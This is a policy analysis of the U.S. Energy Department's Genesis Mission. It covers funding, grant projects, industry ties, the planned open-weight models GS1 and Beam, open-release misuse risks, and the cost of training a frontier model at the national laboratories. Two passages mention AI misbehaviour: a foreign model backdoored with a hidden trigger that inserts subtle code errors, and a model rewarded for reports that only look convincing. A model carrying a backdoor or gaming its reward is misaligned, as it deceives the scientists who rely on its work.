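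DOE described the signatories as "interested in collaborating". Some had answered a request for information, and others already had projects with the laboratories. The announcement gives no dollar amounts, deadlines or duties for any of them. DOE also said that products made for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic", which suggests that it does not want to tie itself to one maker's technology. The 24 signatures are therefore very weak evidence of commitment. By mid-March 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, DOE's Genesis website no longer listed the company among the collaborators, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

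The Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE launched in February 2026 and which is separate from ModCon, asks more of its members. DOE expects them to contribute computing power, technical expertise or AI tokens (a set amount of free model use). In return, they get access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities, according to the Institute for Progress. The consortium matches possible partners, publicises grants and runs working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) names RTI International, a research institute, as its operator. Membership grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 in November.

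Companies make firmer commitments to individual research projects. Lockwood observes in his notes on Genesis that applicants for DOE's 2026 grants essentially had to include an industry partner with a legally binding "letter of commitment", whereas earlier programmes had accepted a non-binding letter of support. He still finds it unclear what the industry partners gain.

### Appropriated, promised and donated money

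Gil said "We are limited by funding" in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* in November 2026. Although the programme announces billions, the largest figures are promises from other agencies and in-kind contributions from companies, and Congress has set aside much less for it. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts what more than 15 agencies say they will contribute, including research awards.

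| Sum | What it is | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $265 million | $150 million for DOE and $115 million for NNSA in the July 2025 budget law | Appropriated for AI | Zhang |
| $320 million | Awards announced in December 2025, mostly to laboratories | Awarded, partly from the budget law and partly from ordinary DOE funds | Zhang |
| $293 million | Competition for research teams, opened in March 2026 | DOE has chosen projects; most of the money comes from regular budgets | Institute for Progress |
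| Over $5 billion | Contributions from more than 15 agencies | Promised | White House |
| $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models, tokens and other help from companies | Promised, in kind | FedScoop |
| $1.2 billion | The president's 2027 request for a DOE office of AI and quantum computing | Both chambers of Congress rejected it | FedScoop |
| Up to $467.8 million | Genesis work at three DOE offices in a Senate draft for 2027 | Not yet law | FedScoop |

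These sums overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The $320 million includes some of the $265 million. It also covers older work, for which Lockwood lists $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running DOE programme in scientific computing, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion experiment. The two central parts of the new platform, ModCon and the American Science Cloud, received $30 million and $40 million.

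The companies' $2.5 billion is useful but less flexible than cash, because a laboratory cannot pay a chemist or repair an X-ray source with tokens. If companies value their gifts at list price, the figure also exceeds what the gifts cost them. The total is still several times what Congress has appropriated specifically for AI at DOE, which supports Gil's argument about private capital. Companies are also helping to pay for new supercomputers at the laboratories.

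DOE has not said how much money it needs in total for the Genesis Mission. Its chief of staff, Carl Coe, said only that "we need a lot more" and that the later years mattered most, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. The laboratories are spending at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, because Congress has not yet agreed on a budget for 2027.

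### Projects, and the search for results

The grant competition drew more than 5,000 proposals, and DOE selected 297 projects, or fewer than 6%, according to a November 2026 speech by Gil described in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. DOE had announced 278 of the projects in July. Universities lead 168 of these, DOE's laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies take part much more often than they lead, and make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. DOE said in July that it could still cancel a selection before paying anything.

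Most of the projects are small trials. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and has to measure whether AI gives it an advantage in one piece of research. After about six months, DOE decides whether the team may compete for a Phase II award of $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams with strong earlier results could apply for Phase II directly, and in October DOE gave 12 such awards, worth $159 million in total (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will build a computer replica of a fusion device, and another will help several laboratories run their particle accelerators.

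This is a good design because DOE will stop funding failing ideas before they become expensive. Under it, the first Phase I decisions are not due until early 2027, so the lack of measured results from these teams is not evidence that they have failed.

The first-year record shows that DOE can organise quickly. It made its first awards within three weeks of the order and chose 278 projects within eight months, though it saved time by building on existing programmes. DOE has also unveiled the platform, and laboratory teams have prepared hundreds of datasets for use in AI. These are all measures of activity, and neither Gil's anniversary interview with FedScoop nor MeriTalk's account of his speech gives a figure for how much faster or better any research has become.

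Gil's measures of success do not fully solve this problem. In December 2025 he named computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. Only the models' ability comes close to measuring scientific results, and a lack of capable models may not be what is holding a field back. The mission's headline goal is even harder to check, because Gil applies it to the roughly $1 trillion the whole country spends on research and development each year. DOE controls only a small part of that spending, and companies would be using AI in their research even without Genesis.

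Some of the individual targets are better because outsiders can check whether they are met. One challenge is to halve the time needed to deploy nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports goals of quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. By contrast, in its slides, DOE promises to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by "up to 10 percent", a target it would meet even if nothing improved.

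### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Many DOE-funded physicists expect their programmes to shrink to pay for Genesis. As Lockwood understands it, DOE took the $293 million from its offices' research budgets, relabelled it as Genesis money, and made the same offices' researchers compete to get it back. Speaking to Zhang (2026) for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

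Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diversion. In written testimony from December 2025, published by the Department of Energy (DOE), Gil described using "existing programmatic investments" along with the new money. The Institute for Progress reports that most of the funding comes from DOE's regular appropriations or from money that laboratories set aside for their own research. No scientist loses anything when DOE puts a Genesis label on an AI project it already funded, though the programme looks bigger than it is. But if DOE moves money from a general physics budget into a competition for AI projects, a physicist whose work does not need AI may well lose out. The evidence shows that ordinary research budgets pay for much of Genesis, but not how many projects ended as a result.

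Riddle (2026) reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that a federal programme he relied on was ending, then won Genesis money for AI-designed genomes. Isaacs calls himself fortunate because his laboratory already developed AI. A biologist without such a project would have had nothing to offer Genesis. Gil says that DOE is not ordering anyone to switch. He explained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that DOE asks high-energy physicists to consider what AI means for their field, without telling them that AI is the most important thing in the world. That request is reasonable, but grant money can redirect a field without any order.

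The president's budget requests give critics a stronger argument. For 2027 he asked for $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office and a 13% cut to the Office of Science, whose materials and chemistry programme would lose 20%, according to AIP. He also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic science, by 55%. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden White House science official, welcomed the Genesis grants but told Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that they could not replace the foundation's work. The foundation replied that its work and DOE's are complementary. They are, which is a reason not to cut either. Congress had largely reversed the previous year's proposed cuts, so these requests are a better guide to what the administration wants than to what scientists will get.

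None of this counts against using companies' models as such. Training a frontier model in-house would have cost DOE far more, and the money would have had to come from the same budget.

### A programme without a founding law

Genesis has weak legal and financial support for what Gil calls a "decade-long endeavor". It became a programme, unlike FASST, which never got beyond a bill. But it was created by an executive order, which a future president could revoke in a day. The order gives the mission no money and makes its main tasks depend on what Congress appropriates.

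Representative Mike Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act in December 2025 to give the order "the force and effect of law". AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two co-sponsors, both Republicans. The bill went to the House science committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 6360 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2025) lists no later stage. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

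DOE officials respond that the mission has support in both parties. Coe said in April that "real fiscal hawks" from both sides supported it, and Gil says he has spent months giving members of Congress demonstrations and technical help. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, was enthusiastic about Genesis at the December 2025 hearing even as she attacked the administration for cutting grants and firing scientists. The Senate's draft budget also suggests that Congress is willing to fund some of the work, if not the new office the president wanted. Yearly appropriations can sustain a programme for a long time, but they are a poor basis for a ten-year agreement with a supplier. DOE cannot promise money that Congress has not approved, and a company has less reason to adapt its models to customers who may lose their budget.

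### Companies that advise and sell

The consortium's members help run its working groups, whose subjects include model development and validation, data standards, and cloud computing. Some members sell models and cloud computing. A company that helps decide how DOE validates models could favour tests its own model passes, perhaps without intending to. A data standard that suits one cloud provider can also make it expensive to switch to another.

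The mission's leaders are also close to its suppliers. IBM, Gil's former employer, and Dell each signed one of the 24 memoranda, and Dell's chief executive joined Gil for the Axios interview about the mission's goals. Representatives of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Google spoke in support of Genesis at Gil's November speech. None of this is improper, and a programme built on partnership needs leaders who understand companies. But these ties make the partners' praise weak evidence that the partnership is good for the public.

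Gil replies that Genesis was always meant to include the private sector, along with universities and philanthropies. The executive order also requires rules on who owns inventions, who may see data and how DOE vets its partners. MeriTalk reports that under the current arrangements, research teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. The Institute for Progress favours partnership provided that public scientists gain access to companies' resources and learn from their experts, and that DOE does not simply hand over money, data and expertise. It recommends full-time staff who know the possible kinds of agreement and can negotiate good ones.

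DOE could reduce the conflict of interest without spending much. Companies can usefully advise on what their models do and how to run them, but laboratory staff should write the tests that decide which models DOE uses, and publish the results where security allows. Staff should also occasionally run important agents on at least two suppliers' models to check whether DOE could switch suppliers.

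## The case for jointly made models that the laboratories can keep

The third position borrows from the other two. A company trains the model, laboratory scientists choose what it should learn and judge the results, and the company releases the weights. DOE avoids most of the training cost, and nobody can later take the model away.

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the usual reasons for holding a model's weights, such as keeping one version for years. It adds that a laboratory may need to operate "without a permanent dependency on an external API", a connection to a model hosted by someone else. Such dependency is a practical concern, since laboratories lost access to Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

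Keeping one version of a model matters most in long projects. Suppose a team uses a model to sort images from a five-year materials experiment, and the supplier updates the model in the third year. If the share of cracked samples then rises, the team cannot easily tell whether the material changed or the model did. A team with its own copy of the weights can find out by running the old version on the new images.

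### What DOE and Arcee AI plan to make

DOE and Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) on 22 July 2026. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as a "trillion-parameter-class" language model, which the company will build on the next generation of its Trinity models. That figure counts all the parameters, but GS1 will probably use only a small share of them for each token. Trinity Large, the company's biggest model when it announced GS1, contains 256 sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token to only four of them. It uses about 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. At the same ratio, a GS1 with one trillion parameters would use about 33 billion.

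Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) says the company will obtain the computers, curate the data, build the practice environments, train the model and manage its release. The laboratories may contribute measurements from their experimental facilities, output and logs from supercomputer simulations, chemistry and materials data, and research software. All of it must first pass DOE's release review, which should keep classified data out.

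In August, DOE made GS1 the first product of its Genesis Open Models Initiative. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* reports that DOE wants outside organisations to supply base models, scientific data and fine-tuning expertise. Reviewers will check whether each contribution is scientifically suitable, comes with the right to share it, has experts available to support it, and is technically compatible. DOE's contributor portal lists Arcee AI as the only existing partner (Department of Energy, 2026).

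The practice environments, which Arcee AI calls "scientific workbenches", are the most distinctive part of the plan. The first ones will cover old supercomputer code, analysis of experiments, simulation campaigns, materials science and energy systems.

One workbench might contain a simulation that stopped halfway. The model would read the logs, work out what went wrong, change the code or settings, restart the run from a saved point and write a report. Software can score some of this work, for example by checking whether the repaired program reproduces known temperatures. Experts have to write rules for scoring the rest, such as rules for judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that uses these scores, so careless rules could teach the model to write reports that merely look convincing. DOE and Arcee AI are also asking for held-out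 tests, which the model is not trained on, to check whether it has become better at research or only at familiar tasks.

At a laboratory, GS1 will use approved tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The surrounding software will record its prompts, actions, code changes and conclusions, and people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. The model "will not receive blanket access to DOE systems". These limits are sensible, but they all depend on the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run GS1 without the limits.

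Arcee AI promised to release GS1 "later this year". As of early December 2026, neither the company nor DOE appears to have released the weights or published any test results, so GS1 is still only a plan and its performance is unknown. The schedule was always tight. The first outside contributors had until 28 August to deliver scientific text and code, eight days later than planned, and until 14 September to deliver training tasks. That left about 15 weeks of the year for the remaining work, so a release in 2027 would be an ordinary delay.

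### Reflection AI and its first model

Reflection AI's May 2026 memorandum with DOE is looser. Axios reports that Reflection will supply models that DOE can customise with its own data, and will use DOE's computers in Genesis research projects. DOE's computers will apparently run the trained models. To develop them, Reflection has secured computing from SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026).

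Axios mentions no role for laboratory scientists in designing or judging the models, though the two sides may cooperate in other ways. If they have no such role, DOE has chosen a supplier of open-weight models more than a partner for making one jointly.

Reflection had not released a frontier model when it signed. On 16 October it published the weights of Beam, its first large language model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The release includes code templates that a laboratory would need for fine-tuning (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*) and tools it would need to measure how customisation changes the model's abilities and safety guardrails.

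Beam is a capable model but not a frontier one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 80.1, while the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 88.3 and 90.6 (Help Net Security, *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, 2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch ranks it tenth among open-weight models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 30 points to the leader's 46. Reflection reportedly plans a larger model for early 2027.

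Reflection says Beam matches the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the computation. It calculated this by multiplying 2 × *N* FLOP per token by the average number of tokens in an answer. Help Net Security notes that this omits prompt processing and server overhead. The saving is plausible, since Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token, but a laboratory should measure it on its own work before relying on it.

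### A copy of the model, or the ability to build one

GS1 would leave DOE with a copy of the model but little ability to make a successor. The planned release includes the weights, a technical report, and some workbenches and demonstrations, but the announcements do not promise the pretraining data or training software.

A technical report also cannot pass on everything that a developer learns. Early in the training of Trinity Large, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. The Decoder explains that the existing method corrected every imbalance by the same amount, so the system kept swinging back and forth. Arcee AI's engineers devised a correction proportional to the imbalance and, short of time, introduced five other fixes at once. Anyone can copy those fixes from the report, but the engineers who found them also know how to spot such a failure and what to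 try first, which will help when the next model fails in some other way.

Laboratory scientists would still gain valuable practice at writing tasks and scoring answers through GS1. Reflection used nearly a million practice environments to train Beam, which suggests that this work is now a large part of developing a model. Contributors also keep ownership of what they supply, so the laboratories could use their workbenches to train another company's model. DOE could learn more by placing a few of its staff on Arcee AI's training team and securing the training code, logs and intermediate versions of the model in a binding agreement. Even then, it would learn less than the Swiss public institutions that trained their own model, Apertus.

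DOE should also compare GS1 with the simpler option of downloading a finished open-weight model and fine-tuning it. Arcee AI used to work this way and admits that it was "the faster and cheaper path". On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). A laboratory can therefore keep an American model without helping to make one.

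Joint development has two possible advantages over fine-tuning an existing model. DOE can add scientific text and code at earlier stages of training, and it can insist on knowing where the rest of the data came from. It is unclear whether adding scientific material earlier produces a better scientific model than fine-tuning does. The laboratories could test this by training Muse Spark Open or Beam on the same workbenches and comparing the results with GS1.

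### Whether small American firms can keep up

Training costs already strain both of DOE's open-weight partners. Arcee AI spent about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital it had raised, to train Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia chips for 33 days. Reflection used more than four times as many chip-days on Beam's reinforcement learning alone, running about 10,500 chips of the same generation for four weeks. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection pays SpaceX about $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion that Reflection has raised would cover that rent for about two and a half years if it had no other expenses.

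This spending has not closed the gap. Neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, even by their makers' own figures. The reasoning version of Arcee AI's Trinity Large nearly equalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one test of agents, with 91.9 points to 93.3. But it scored 76.3 to Opus's 89.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which is worrying because Trinity Large is the predecessor of a scientific model.

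The best open-weight models are fairly close behind the closed ones. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind on one measure of progress. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, it is 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models.

Such overall figures can mislead a laboratory. Science makes up only a quarter of the current index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The newsletter Interconnects, whose author works on open models at the research institute Ai2, warns that an average can hide a large difference on a single test. Moonshot AI's published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals contain such a difference. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced them in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

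| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 42.3 | 15.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 41.8 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 58.2 | 68.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 57.9 | 40.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro almost equals Claude Opus 5.5 on general command-line work but scores 25 points lower on the scientific tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 does little better than Kimi on those tasks, so a closed model is not always the stronger choice. Interconnects expects open models to stay close in coding because public code is plentiful and software can check the answers. Scientific work has less public training material and fewer answers that software can check, and the GS1 workbenches would supply more of both. The scores therefore give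 some support to GS1's design, though they also show how large a gap it has to close.

GS1 can be worth having even if the best closed model outperforms it. A laboratory could use a hosted model for open research and keep GS1 for restricted data, long projects and emergencies. For those uses, GS1 only needs to be good enough for researchers to get their work done.

A Chinese open-weight model is technically capable of doing this job today, and a copy on an isolated machine cannot send data to its developer. But the developer could have trained it to behave differently in certain situations, for instance to insert subtle errors into some kinds of code, and testers might never find the trigger. Arcee AI argues that institutions doing sensitive work should care who trained a model and which country's laws govern its developer. Arcee profits from this argument, but it is sound for a nuclear weapons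 laboratory.

### Repairs after release, and misuse

If users discover that GS1 makes a systematic error in reading simulation logs, someone has to retrain it, test the new version and persuade laboratories to replace their copies. The announcements do not assign this work to anyone. DOE states only that the institution using the model has to design and enforce its own controls. That institution also has to supply the hardware. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a trillion weights occupy about two terabytes. Compressing them to four bits each reduces this to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. Either version can run at a supercomputing centre but not on a researcher's desktop computer.

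The best argument for holding weights is that a laboratory could keep using its copy if the model's developer failed or was sold. It might not receive improved versions, however. FutureSearch cites a report that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. If Nvidia bought Reflection, DOE would depend on one company for both chips and open-weight models.

Public release also cannot be undone. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, written for its open-weight models, acknowledges that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release. Some open-weight models are already capable enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

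Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not achieve much. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model still solved 81% of the problems in the company's hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The greater worry with scientific models is chemistry and biology. A model that can diagnose why an experiment failed and suggest what to try next would help both legitimate chemists and people trying to make poisons. DOE's release review examines each contribution separately and may miss what a model can do after learning from all of them. Testers therefore need to examine the finished model before DOE and Arcee AI release it. The two may have to organise this testing themselves because, as FutureSearch notes, the White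 House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews.

Companies' views on openness tend to match their interests. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of the risk of cyber and biological attacks, and that Nvidia signed a letter against "premature restrictions". Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia has invested in several open-weight developers and sells chips to people who run their models.

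Arcee AI could give all 17 laboratories the weights of GS1 under an irrevocable licence without publishing them. The laboratories could then run, preserve and adapt the model just as well as if the weights were public, but outside scientists could not inspect or improve it. That would be a serious loss if GS1 mostly repairs Fortran and manages simulations, and in that case DOE should publish the weights. If tests show that GS1 gives substantial help with dangerous chemistry or biology, the private licence is the better choice.

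### Where the three positions part

Supporters of all three positions agree that the laboratories need capable models and should put their data to use. They disagree partly because they expect different answers to five practical questions. The case for training in-house depends on whether DOE could afford the computers and staff, and on whether any public laboratory has shown it can do such work. The case for partnership is stronger the more useful companies' models are in everyday laboratory work. To test models for nuclear risk, the government may need its own frontier model, or it may need only good access to the companies' models. The value of keeping weights, whoever trained them, depends on how likely a supplier is to disappear and how much work would stop if it did.

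## Whether the laboratories have the computers and money to train a frontier model

DOE could probably pay for one frontier training run, but a leading company spends more each year on research computing alone than DOE spends on its whole Office of Science. DOE's existing computers would need about a year or more to complete the run. A much larger machine planned at Argonne could do it in weeks or months, but DOE wants private investors to finance the machine and has not announced when it will open.

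### How long the training would take

Whether a laboratory's computer can train a frontier model depends on how much arithmetic the model needs and how much the computer can do. By the rule of thumb given earlier, pretraining takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of weights used per token and *D* is the number of tokens. For each weight, the computer uses two operations to predict a token: it multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a total. It uses about four more to work out how to correct the weight.

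The number of FLOP a computer can supply is:

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

The fraction is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data, and some fail during a long run. The calculations below use 35%, but an inexperienced team could achieve a much lower fraction.

Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be enough to train a model that uses one trillion weights per token on 83 trillion tokens. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and some newer models have probably taken more. The LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

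Oak Ridge's newest AI machine, Lux, has just over 4,000 AMD chips. OLCF, the laboratory's computing facility, lists Lux's peak speed for training with 8-bit numbers as 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. At 35% of that peak, Lux would do 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second and would need about 830 days to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Oak Ridge's older flagship, Frontier, would be slower, taking more than three years. Its 37,632 AMD chips each have a 16-bit peak of 383 teraflops (3.83 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second), so together they would perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at 35% of peak. Livermore's El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons, reached 16.7 exaflops on an AI benchmark, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At that speed, the training run would take 11 months, though the benchmark is only a rough guide to training speed.

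The planned Argonne machine, Solstice, would be much faster than Lux. It and a smaller companion, Equinox, would have 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a combined peak of 2,200 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. That is 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second) per chip, but only for 4-bit numbers and with sparsity, a technique that skips zeros and that developers seldom use in training. Without sparsity the peak halves to 10 petaflops, and with 8-bit numbers it halves again to 5. At that rate, Solstice's 100,000 chips would have a peak of 500 exaflops, 25 times that of Lux.

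| Machine | Status | Assumed training speed | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Running | 5 exaflops | 3.1 years | 8.2 years |
| Lux | Running | 7 exaflops | 2.3 years | 5.9 years |
| El Capitan | Running, for weapons work | 16.7 exaflops | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| Equinox | Planned | 17.5 exaflops | 11 months | 2.4 years |
| Solstice | Planned | 175 exaflops | 33 days | 86 days |

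These times assume that the whole machine does nothing else and that reinforcement learning uses the chips as efficiently as pretraining, which it usually does not. Other reasonable assumptions would change the figures but not the overall conclusion. Lux would still need 19 months for the smaller run if it reached 50% of its peak, and Solstice would need 66 days if its staff trained with 16-bit numbers.

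OpenAI has already trained a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, on a machine like Solstice. The training used more than 100,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, according to Nvidia. Solstice would draw 200 megawatts of power, but Nvidia says that it and the cloud company Oracle are planning newer systems that will draw several gigawatts.

A very long training run on an older machine would make little sense, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who waited a year and bought better equipment might finish first. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth attempting.

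A delayed machine could also be too small to train a frontier model by the time it opens. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Solstice would take 33 days to train a model of Grok 4's size. If compute kept growing at that rate, Solstice would take 165 days to train the frontier model of a year later and more than two years to train that of the year after. The LessWrong post predicts that a model in 2028 will need 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would occupy Solstice for 3.6 years.

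The laboratories already have enough computing power to train less ambitious models. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eightieth of Grok 4's total. Lux could supply that in 10 days.

### One run is affordable, but staying at the frontier is not

A chip with an 8-bit peak of 5 petaflops, running at 35% of that peak, would take 79 million hours to supply 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, the final training run would cost about $320 million. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $830 million. DOE could fund either run if Congress wanted it to.

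Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that much of the world's AI computing is outside the frontier labs, so DOE could in principle rent 100,000 chips for a few months instead of waiting for its own machine, and keep the weights of the model it trains. It would have to outbid other customers, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

The larger problem is what happens before and after the final run.

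| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion | Renting chips for one final training run, as calculated above |
| About $1 billion a year | DOE's office for advanced scientific computing |
| $2.4 billion a year | The original FASST bill, which would have authorised $12 billion over five years |
| At least $6 billion in 18 months | First phase of the AI computing centre that Argonne wants private investors to finance |
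| About $8 billion a year | DOE's whole Office of Science |
| About $9 billion in 2025 | OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development |
| Nearly $40 billion a year | Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Almost $1 trillion a year | All companies' capital spending on AI |

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, and the Anthropic figure from Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving millions of customers, which DOE would not have to do. OpenAI's figure is the fairer comparison because it covers only research and development, and it is still larger than the Office of Science's budget. FASST's funding at its highest would have been about a quarter as much each year, and it would also have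 had to cover data, applications and staff.

Most of that spending goes on experiments. Developers train many small models to choose a design, restart runs that go wrong, and abandon ideas that fail. An $830 million final run would be less than a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 spending on research computing. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more, because OpenAI ran more experiments. A laboratory could save some money by copying published methods if it accepted being somewhat behind.

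Data and staff cost less than chips but may be harder to get. If FASST's 500 new researchers each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $250 million a year. Grider (2025), in *From Leader to Fast Follower*, a slide presentation from Los Alamos, warns that staff can double their pay elsewhere without leaving home. Grider thinks interest in AI may make it easier to attract people but harder to keep the best ones.

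Once the model was trained, the laboratories would also need computing power to run it. Suppose it uses 100 billion weights per token, and each of the laboratories' roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff has agents that process 10 million tokens a day. At 2 FLOP per weight for each token, this comes to 8 × 10²² FLOP a day. Computers that generate answers often reach only about a tenth of their peak speed, because reading data from memory slows them down. Serving the staff would therefore take up nearly half of Lux.

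The hardware also has to be replaced. If DOE bought a $6 billion machine and used it for five years, the cost would average $1.2 billion a year, more than the current budget for advanced computing. At $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 200-megawatt machine would add about $120 million a year. By its third year, the machine would probably be too slow to train a frontier model, though still useful for other research.

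DOE could thus train one model near the frontier as a national project, either by cutting back other science or with new money. It could not expect to do this every year without a much larger budget.

### The public share of AI computing

Governments and universities used to own much of the world's AI computing capacity, but the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public capacity still grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity grows by half each year.

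These worldwide figures show how far the public sector as a whole has fallen behind, though they do not show DOE's share. In 2019, Oak Ridge's Summit was among the world's leading AI machines. To hold that position now, DOE would have to match the spending of companies that expect to earn the money back.

The gap may widen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading machines has doubled every nine months. If the trend continues, the largest machine in 2030 would need two million chips, cost about $200 billion and draw nine gigawatts. According to the paper, electricity will probably be the main constraint. The laboratories own large sites that they could offer to a company to build on.

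### What DOE and its partners are building

DOE now hopes to get large computers by sharing them with companies. "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). According to a DOE official in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), companies supply the computers and the capital, DOE hosts the computers, and both use them. The details of these arrangements vary considerably.

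| Machine and laboratory | Chips | Date and status | Who pays | Who owns or runs it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Just over 4,000 from AMD | Planned for early 2026; opened in mid-November | AMD, DOE and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | Oak Ridge leases and runs it | Half for Genesis, half for paying users |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD; number not announced | Delivery in 2028, users from 2029 | DOE and companies; split not announced | Oak Ridge will host it; owner not announced | Split not announced |
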